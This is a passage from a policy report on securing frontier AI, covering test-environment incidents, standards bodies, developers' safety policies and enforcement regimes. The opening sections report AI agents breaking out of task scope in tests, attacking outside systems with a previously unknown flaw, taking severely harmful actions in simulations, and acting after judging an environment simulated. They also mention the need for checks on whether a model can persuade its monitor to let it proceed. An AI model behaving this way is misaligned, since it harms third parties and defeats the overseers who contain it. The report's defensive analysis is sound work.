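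The lessons from UK AISI's own incident are more concrete. Two of them closely match the US practices on network access and monitoring, and the third is to check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. UK AISI now does this because, in a number of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. None of the ten technical measures under the first US practice includes this check, though it takes little effort and removes one incentive to break out. It is only a partial fix, because some agents in the UK tests misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

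Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, government guidance that covers only testing AI for cybersecurity work. It recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The US agencies also want clear instructions, but as one of many controls.

### Why older standards fit only in part

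Much of the older security guidance still applies. Nine of the ten technical measures under the first US practice cite existing cybersecurity guidance, mostly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The exception is the advice to tell an agent the limits of its task. Older standards contain little about how to word a task for the software they protect.

However, a standard can cite an old control that wasn't written for this problem. Security standards usually start from what an organisation has to protect, and a test range full of invented companies holds almost nothing of value. Anthropic acknowledged that such a range may look low-risk for this reason. The danger in 2026 came from what the agent could do to others, which an inventory of the developer's assets would not show.

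Standards for human insiders rely heavily on vetting people, and even the SL5 draft has no measures specific to misaligned models yet. The closest equivalent to vetting a model is testing its behaviour before release, but Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

It is also hard to establish afterwards why an agent acted as it did. In July, for example, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning largely at face value, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61, NIST's guideline on responding to cybersecurity incidents, do not adequately address hidden reasons for decisions or abnormal behaviour that operators cannot control. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may then shut down far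 more than it needs to.

### Would ordinary hygiene have been enough?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the OpenAI breach was more a problem of containment than of an attacker, and that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's evidence largely supports this. The company believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its models got into the victims' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so better security on the victims' side would also have helped. After its own incident, UK AISI told businesses that standard cyber hygiene was still the most effective response.

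The OpenAI case is harder to explain this way. The company had controls to isolate the test, but its models got past them by using a previously unknown flaw, which routine patching would not have removed. Ordinary precautions such as separating networks and limiting privileges might still have contained the damage. OpenAI responded with tighter access controls and regular security testing, but also with closer monitoring of models' reasoning and more work on alignment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger safety and security standards across the industry and lists insecure software and weak access controls among problems that have persisted for decades.

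In the UK case, the institute wanted its agents online so that the test would resemble a real attack. No control had broken, and isolating the agents completely would have defeated part of the test's purpose. The institute needed to allow some connections while blocking harmful actions as they happened. The network controls for this already exist, but judging whether an agent's message to a stranger is part of the exercise is a newer task.

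Better-behaved models would make all of this easier, but developers can't count on them yet. In a simulated copy of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply in the real world, partly because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. But a September evaluation, listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

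Basic security hygiene would probably have prevented most of the incidents whose causes are public, and it is the cheapest place to start. But it now has to meet a higher standard. A stray internet connection in a test range used to be a minor fault that might go unnoticed for years, but an agent that spends 30 hours looking for a way to finish its task is likely to find it. New controls are most justified for live monitoring of agents, checks on whether a model can persuade a monitor to let it proceed, and the design of the tasks themselves.

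### What the agencies leave for later

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the US document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments, but no developer has to follow it. UK AISI likewise says it is not trying to mandate requirements, though it hopes the practices could later inform formal technical standards. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute has no legal power even to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

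*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urged comprehensive emergency plans for such events a year before Anthropic's disclosure. Much of the detail is still missing. The US agencies list incident severity scores as future work, along with the use of AI systems to attack-test critical systems, where a test that went out of scope could do real damage.

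NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, held before the summer's disclosures. The future work it lists includes evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. That division should probably cover outside evaluators too. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same evaluation partner, and Anthropic blamed the open connection in the first three on a misunderstanding between the two companies.

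## Who writes the standards, and how?

Nobody is in overall charge of AI security standards. Committees of national delegations write the international and European ones, the US agency NIST writes its own, and private groups publish drafts that anyone may adopt or ignore.

| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | Pace | Public drafts? | Standing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each | Usually about three years | Late drafts only | Voluntary |
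| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from 34 countries, plus observers | National bodies, with a second count by population | Just over three years for its first AI Act standard | At the enquiry stage | Voluntary, but can give a presumption of compliance with EU law |
| ETSI | More than 900 member organisations, including companies | Its own committee for a specification, national bodies for a European standard | Under a year for its AI standard | At the enquiry stage | Voluntary |
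| NIST | Anyone may comment | NIST | AI overlays under way since August 2025 | Yes | Voluntary for companies, widely followed by federal agencies |
| SL5 Task Force | Invited specialists, though anyone may send feedback | A small core team | One year to version 0.1 | Yes | None |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsoring companies and outside contributors | Boards drawn mostly from sponsors | No fixed timetable | Largely | Advice |
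| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | No fixed timetable | Rarely | Advice |

### Committees of national delegations

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, run a joint committee on information technology called JTC 1. Within it, subcommittee 27 handles information security, including ISO/IEC 27001, and subcommittee 42 handles AI. Each country has one vote in each subcommittee. Companies can't vote, but their employees can join as experts if a national standards body appoints them.

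Every stage needs a ballot, including the decision to begin. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) lists a ballot, open until 20 April, on whether subcommittee 42 should start a project on teams of people and machines. In February 2026 subcommittee 27 registered a project (ISO/IEC 26160) to adapt the Common Criteria, an established scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, to AI. At the usual pace, the result would appear in early 2029. Under the SL5 draft, developers should be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states by then.

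The main European committee is JTC 21, set up in June 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests standards to support a law. JTC 21's experts write them, the national bodies comment and vote, and the Commission checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and review drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

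Outsiders see little of this work. Working documents stay inside the committee, and a code of conduct requires participants to get consent before revealing each other's identity or affiliation. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

### NIST and the private groups

NIST's staff write its documents, publish free drafts and ask for comments. The agency makes the final decision, so it can move quickly when it wants to. NIST and two partner agencies published their guidance on control incidents about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Work on the overlays for AI systems has been slower.

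The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025. A core team of engineers and security strategists leads a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. An executive track of senior security people advises on direction. An undated page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, lists only about 50 participants across both tracks, so the group may have grown. Over nine months, the task force held workshops and ran research programmes, and five working groups on machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff developed and tested the controls.

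Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, former security chiefs from Google, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They add that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document. Developers' staff therefore helped shape the draft, but their participation does not commit their companies to it.

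The other two groups mostly publish advice. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, works through groups of volunteers from its sponsors and elsewhere. One of them wrote *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a guide to putting existing security frameworks into practice. The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 for companies that build frontier models, so it has the most relevant expertise and the least independence of any group in the table.

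### From a British code to a European standard

A text can pass through several of these bodies. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security began as advice from the British government.

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | British and US cybersecurity agencies publish guidelines for developing AI securely | Starting point |
| May 2024 | The UK government consults on a draft code of practice | The advice becomes 12 principles |
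| 31 January 2025 | The UK publishes the final code | A 13th principle covers disposing of data and models |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes a technical specification, TS 104 223 | An international body now owns the text |
| September to November 2025 | A draft European standard goes out for public enquiry | National bodies can comment and vote |
| December 2025 | ETSI releases the European standard, EN 304 223 | National bodies have approved it |

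The specification's content changed much less than its status when it became a European standard. According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, the specification had 13 core principles, 72 more detailed ones that organisations can track, and five phases from design to end of life. The European standard has the same 13 principles and five phases, according to ETSI's 14 January announcement (ETSI, 2026). The documents are also almost the same length. The specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has 15 pages, and the September draft of the European standard has 16.

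The last step brought more authority. ETSI's committee can approve a specification by itself, but a European standard must pass a vote of national standards organisations, which then adopt it as their own. Slovenia's organisation had adopted this one by 7 January 2026, according to its entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). But the standard is still voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

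The final code became a European standard in about 11 months, which is very fast. ETSI started with a finished text that a government had already consulted on, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the British-American guidelines also contributed to it. The requirements are general enough for most organisations to accept.

### Why the standards for the AI Act are late

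JTC 21 had a much harder job. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or as safety parts of products) by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission renewed the request in June 2025 with a later deadline, which the committee also missed.

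In October 2025 the two parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, tried to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its public enquiry could also skip the final vote, but comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition.

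The shortcut works only if the national bodies approve the draft. In the enquiry that closed in January 2026, they rejected EN 18286, the standard on quality management, because too few countries voted for it and those countries represented too little of the population. ETUC reports that the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. On 31 July CEN-CENELEC announced that it had published the standard, the first to support the AI Act, though the Parliament's briefing dates publication to October.

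The cybersecurity standard will take longer. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. It covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

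Even when the set of standards is complete, it will not be aimed at frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the AI Act's category for models such as GPT and Gemini. It was pointing their developers to a code of practice instead.

Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, a group working on AI standards, attributes the delay to the size of the task, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requests for standards in areas with no established practice. By the time the law was adopted, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had noticed that experts were still struggling to agree on which projects to start and what they should cover.

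Existing international standards did not save much work either. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that ISO and the IEC published in 2023, and ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. One reason was that the two texts define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still harm other people, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

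Standard-setting in the EU is often slow outside AI too. Smith mentions a cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average drafting time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still very long for AI, since a process that ended that month would have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

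### Should developers write their own rules?

Supporters of developer-led standards usually argue that developers know the systems best, and that open committees are slow and may lack expertise. Opponents usually argue that developers will write rules that suit themselves.

Openness alone can't explain why JTC 21 was slow, because ETSI also put its text through a public enquiry and a national vote, and finished in under a year. JTC 21 probably took longer because it had to write many of its texts from scratch and because their wording has legal consequences, which gives every participant more reason to fight over it.

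The evidence that committees lack expertise is also weak. When the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, the main problems were the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Some of the technical gaps exist across the whole field. Security staff from leading developers were involved in the SL5 draft, but it still has no reliable way to detect poisoned data. The European cybersecurity draft has a similar weakness, because it lets a company substitute other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies this in its documentation.

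The worry about self-interest has a well-known precedent in American electrical wiring. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires, recruited people to join the private association behind the US electrical code and vote against a plastic alternative. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this lobbying was not immune from antitrust law. The association's open membership had made the tactic possible, so letting anyone join is not much protection if one side can afford to recruit more voters.

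Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. Citing a spring 2025 survey, the Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 answered the survey. If more than half of the respondents belonged to these four groups, the groups made up at least 38% of the committee, even if everyone who did not answer worked for industry.

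That makes a takeover by numbers alone unlikely, but it does not measure influence. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. Attending meetings for years is also expensive. The EU gives the trade unions' confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in every field, which is a small sum for a large technology company. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the European Commission, but its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process. Outsiders can't properly check either side's account until the committee publishes affiliations.

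The SL5 draft's controls are far stricter than developers' current practice, which suggests that their staff didn't simply write down what was convenient. However, the draft is optional, and it lets each developer decide which models it covers and accredit its own buildings. Self-interest could do the most damage in these decisions. It would make sense for developers' engineers to help write the controls, and for someone else to decide when the controls apply and whether a company has met them.

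### When rivals agree on rules

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a shared security standard can be such an agreement. US courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually judge standards case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A US law from 2004 confirms this approach for organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, and can limit the damages they pay. It does not protect the companies that take part, and a group that admits members only by invitation might not qualify.

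The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling each other about a new kind of attack is fairly safe. Agreeing on minimum controls is riskier if only the largest firms can afford them, and RAND's benchmark for SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. An agreement to hold back new models until every rival had met the standard would be much riskier, because it would directly restrict what customers can buy.

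On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, since rivals can favour the same policy independently. The suit is not about security standards, but strict security could also slow research, so a joint commitment to something like SL5 might attract a similar claim.

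Developers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

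Guidance is probably enough for ordinary security controls, because industries have long written technical standards together without an antitrust exemption. Companies can also reduce the legal risk by working through a government agency. US antitrust law generally allows rivals to lobby the government jointly, so they can all press NIST for a strict overlay and then each decide separately whether to adopt it.

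## Why would an AI developer meet a costly security standard?

A private AI developer can ignore every standard described so far. The risk of theft gives it a reason to buy some protection, though probably less than society would want. Several developers have also made public promises about security, and some signed joint declarations in the autumn of 2026. Other American industries with a similar problem went further and set up bodies that check and penalise companies.

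### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have published a frontier safety policy, which explains which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. The evaluation group METR counted 12 such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and 11 of them cover the security of model weights. Developers usually promise to protect a model's weights better once tests show that the model has reached a certain capability.

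| Developer and date of policy | Trigger | Promised protection for weights | Main exception | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | The company's own "ASL-3" standard or better | Stronger security, around SL4, is only a recommendation for the whole industry | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide, and outsiders review procedure about once a year |
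| OpenAI, 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The company's own standard, with no RAND level | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | An internal group advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Critical capability levels" | For misuse risks, SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | In earlier versions, adoption could depend on what other companies did | Internal governance bodies |
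| Meta, 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Access for a few experts, and protection against theft | Only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Senior managers |
| xAI, 2025 | None specific to weights | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker | Attacks by states | Internal "risk owners" |

None of the five developers firmly promises to keep out the most capable state attackers. The policies are also hard to compare because the companies use different standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on NIST's SP 800-53, an auditing scheme from the accountancy profession, RAND's report on model weights and several other documents.

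The policies also change often. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, says the company raised its standard for misuse risks from RAND's SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a "High" model and while it develops a "Critical" one. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a large cost without a legal order. But it came after a model had broken out of a test, and people outside a company can't see a quiet theft the way they can see an incident like that.

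### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic is unusually open about the problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for all developers in separate columns. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use of such a model.

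The gap is similar for models that could automate AI research. The industry column again calls for about SL4, and controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, central logs of its AI development, and published risk reports with some outside review.

Anthropic explains the difference as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. Its policy was stricter until February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe an earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the new version contains almost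 no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

Two firmer promises remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it at least matches them. But developers keep most of their security secret, so Anthropic may never have enough evidence to trigger the second promise.

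Anthropic's published schedule is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027, and will count the effort a success if it completes "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

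The SL5 draft assumes that developers can work on isolated networks, and one project on the roadmap bears directly on that assumption. Anthropic set out to test how extreme security would affect its researchers' productivity. It moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to free resources for more ordinary security work, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of old targets. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the matching physical security and gave no figure for lost productivity.

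### The insider exception

Anthropic also narrowed a security promise shortly before having to keep it. On 14 May 2025 it changed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or insiders working for a state. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

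Critics suspected that Anthropic had rewritten the standard because it could not meet the old wording in time. They also argued that the exception is wider than it looks. It covers staff who can request access to systems that process the weights, and a hacker who takes over such an employee's account has the same access.

Anthropic gives a different account in its changelog. The biological threat it was considering involves many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. For models that automate research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself.

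This is a reasonable argument about how much harm a theft would add, but it leaves unanswered the point about hacked accounts and why the company reached this view a week before the standard took effect. The timing supports the critics' suspicion but doesn't prove it. Either way, the change makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important respect, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders.

### What level have they reached?

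*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the best public estimate, which puts developers at roughly SL3. The essay gives no method for the estimate and cites no outside audit. It lists two measures at Anthropic that come closer to SL4. The company lets machines run only approved programs and limits how fast data can leave. However, Anthropic enforces the data limit through the network, whereas SL4 calls for a hardware limit, which a hacker could not switch off remotely.

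The estimate of "roughly SL3" could be too high, because RAND's scale depends on whether an attacker would succeed by any route, and one neglected route can undo a few strong controls. It could also be too low, since developers have good reasons not to publish their defences. Without independent tests against a common standard, it is an informed guess about a group of companies. It probably hides differences between them, so it is weak evidence about any one company.

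### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

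- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

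Banks have long organised their risk controls in a similar way, and the design makes sense because each layer checks people who might prefer to overlook a fault. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The controls Mascellino describes deal more with what models do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, than with the theft of their weights, so an auditor could approve all four layers at a company that protected its weights poorly.

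The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This may prove the most useful part of the agreement, because auditors need standards to audit against.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, although both joined the American declaration, as did OpenAI and Anthropic.

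Both declarations make it more embarrassing for a signatory to do nothing, but they give no one the power to check whether a company has kept its commitments or to penalize it if it hasn't.

### How other industries made companies comply

Mitch and colleagues studied American industries that had done more than make promises about security. They say they reviewed seven security regimes, although their overview lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. They chose regimes that applied mainly to non-government organisations in the United States and that differed in who led them, what they protected and whether participation was mandatory, but they did not select them for success.

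They concluded that an effective regime needs four elements, and that weakness in any of them leads to more gaps in security:

- Leadership and institutional capacity. The electricity industry's own body had trouble getting every company to follow its standards until Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005.
- Security requirements. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without a review, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.
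- Compliance verification. Defence contractors at first certified themselves, but audits in 2019 found that some had not even introduced a second factor at login. Many must now pass an outside assessment.
- Enforcement. Regulators can fine companies, withdraw licences or contracts, or publish violations. They mostly use these powers as a threat while the company fixes the problem.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects health records, has legal force but few government staff to enforce it. It applies to more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations, each of which must assess the risks to its electronic records and choose suitable safeguards. The health department can impose fines, the worst offenders can go to prison, and a public web page known as the "wall of shame" lists large breaches.

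In the early years, the department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit, it found widespread failures. According to its report on the 2016–2017 audits, only 14% of the healthcare organisations audited on their duty to analyse their risks had substantially met it. Each organisation chooses its safeguards based on that analysis, so the whole regime depends on it.

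The department could not follow up at this scale. Its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the audits covered just 8 of 180 requirements. A regulator of frontier AI would have less of a problem because it would oversee only a handful of companies, but it would need people with much rarer skills.

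The payment card industry set up its security regime without a statute. After widespread fraud, the large card networks agreed on a common Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), with 12 main requirements for shops, banks and payment processors. The networks enforce it through contracts that let them penalise the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank can pass the cost on to the shop or drop it. Few shops can afford to stop taking cards, so the networks can act as gatekeepers and enforce the standard by refusing to deal with those that break it.

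Even so, compliance has been patchy. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 55.4% of the organisations it examined in 2016 were fully compliant at an interim check. The share fell to 27.9% in 2019 and rose to 43.4% in 2020. Full compliance means passing every applicable requirement at once, so a company that failed may have had only a minor fault.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, which Mitch and colleagues cite, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 known flaws and asked six commercial scanning services to check it. None of the six fully followed the scanning rules, and some certified the shop while major flaws remained. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with a simple tool of their own and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them.

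In both industries, many organisations fell short of the standard while officially taking part in the regime, which shows that a penalty is not enough when the checks are weak. These numbers can't show whether government or industry does better, because they measure different things.

Mitch and colleagues conclude from the industry-led cases that enforcement in such regimes still depends on government powers. The evidence only half supports this. It fits electricity, but the card networks rely on contracts, and elsewhere in the study Mitch and colleagues describe them as acting independently of government. The card industry had leverage because it controlled something every shop needed. Browser makers later used similar control over the companies that vouch for websites. AI developers depend on chip makers, cloud providers and large customers, but none of these has yet made strong weight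 security a general condition of doing business.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues used the cases to sketch three regimes for AI developers and a looser fourth option. They then rated each one.

| Option | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet standards, with inspections and fines | High | High | High |
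| Authorisation for federal use | Only developers that meet the standards may supply government agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and agencies offer intelligence, attack tests and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

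The first option, the strictest of the four, would sort developers by how much computation they use to train their models. The top tier would start at 10²⁶ operations, and developers in it would have to defend against states and let government teams test their systems by attacking them. The option's targets correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4, which are below SL5.

The proposed fines also look small next to the cost of security. In the first section's invented example, a security programme cost a developer $300 million a year and prevented $120 million in expected losses, so skipping it saved a net $180 million a year. Under the study's illustrative scale, repeatedly failing to put core controls in place would bring a fine of $500,000 to $10 million per case. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine. For wilful negligence, the fine would start at $10 million and could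 grow by $5 million a day, reaching $180 million in 34 days. The regulator could also halt the training of new models. Most of the pressure to comply would come from daily fines and the power to stop training, and smaller fines would mainly serve as warnings.

Federal purchasing is a gentler tool, and its strength depends on how much a developer wants the government's business. It currently has a loophole because agencies can use some frontier models through cloud services that the government has already approved. The developer therefore does not have to apply the full set of controls to the internal systems where it builds the models, which are the systems a thief would most want to enter.

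Certification by an industry consortium could start soonest and would draw on developers' expertise. But a company could refuse to join, or leave if the standard became too strict. The consortium would also have to publish its members' failures, which would be awkward because those members run it.

### What the study cannot show

The ratings in the table are judgements, and nobody has tried any of the options on AI developers. The historical cases support the ratings to some extent, but less than the number of industries suggests. Every regime had all four elements to some degree, so Mitch and colleagues could not compare regimes with and without a given element. They also had no comparison group of similar industries without a regime. Companies in a regulated industry might have improved their security anyway, for example after a series of expensive thefts.

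Data on actual security were scarce too, and Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best results. Compliance is only a rough measure of security, since a company can satisfy an outdated rule and still be easy to steal from.

The evidence about AI companies is thinner still. The 17 interviews took place between January and March 2025 and included relatively few current employees of AI developers. Some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. The study is most convincing on a narrower point, that companies' reports about themselves are unreliable without outside checks. Several of its cases support this independently. All five developers' security promises currently rest largely on such reports.

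### Does security pay more when others adopt it?

Some security measures are worth little until other people use them. Encrypted email, for example, is useless to someone whose correspondents cannot read it. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter modelled how such measures spread. In their model, each user's benefit grows with the number of other users, and a user adopts a protocol only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

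Suppose ten email providers are considering a new protocol. Adopting it costs each $550,000, and each gains $100,000 for every other provider that has adopted it.

| Other providers that have adopted | Benefit | Cost | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $550,000 | –$550,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $550,000 | –$250,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $550,000 | –$50,000 |
| 6 | $600,000 | $550,000 | +$50,000 |
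| 9 | $900,000 | $550,000 | +$350,000 |

All ten providers would be better off if everyone adopted the protocol, but none wants to go first. Once six have it, the other four will join without any pressure, so the difficulty is getting to six. The providers could agree to switch on the same day, or someone could subsidise the early adopters. A government could require some of them to adopt, or a supplier could bundle the protocol with a product that people already want. None of these measures has to last, because adoption sustains itself once six providers have joined.

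Securing model weights differs from adopting an email protocol in two ways. First, it is useful to a company that does it alone, because it protects that company's weights from theft even if other developers leave theirs unsecured. This explains why developers have reached some level of security without being forced to. Second, the last email provider wants to join once most others have adopted a protocol, but the last AI developer may gain by staying out once most others have accepted slow and costly security.

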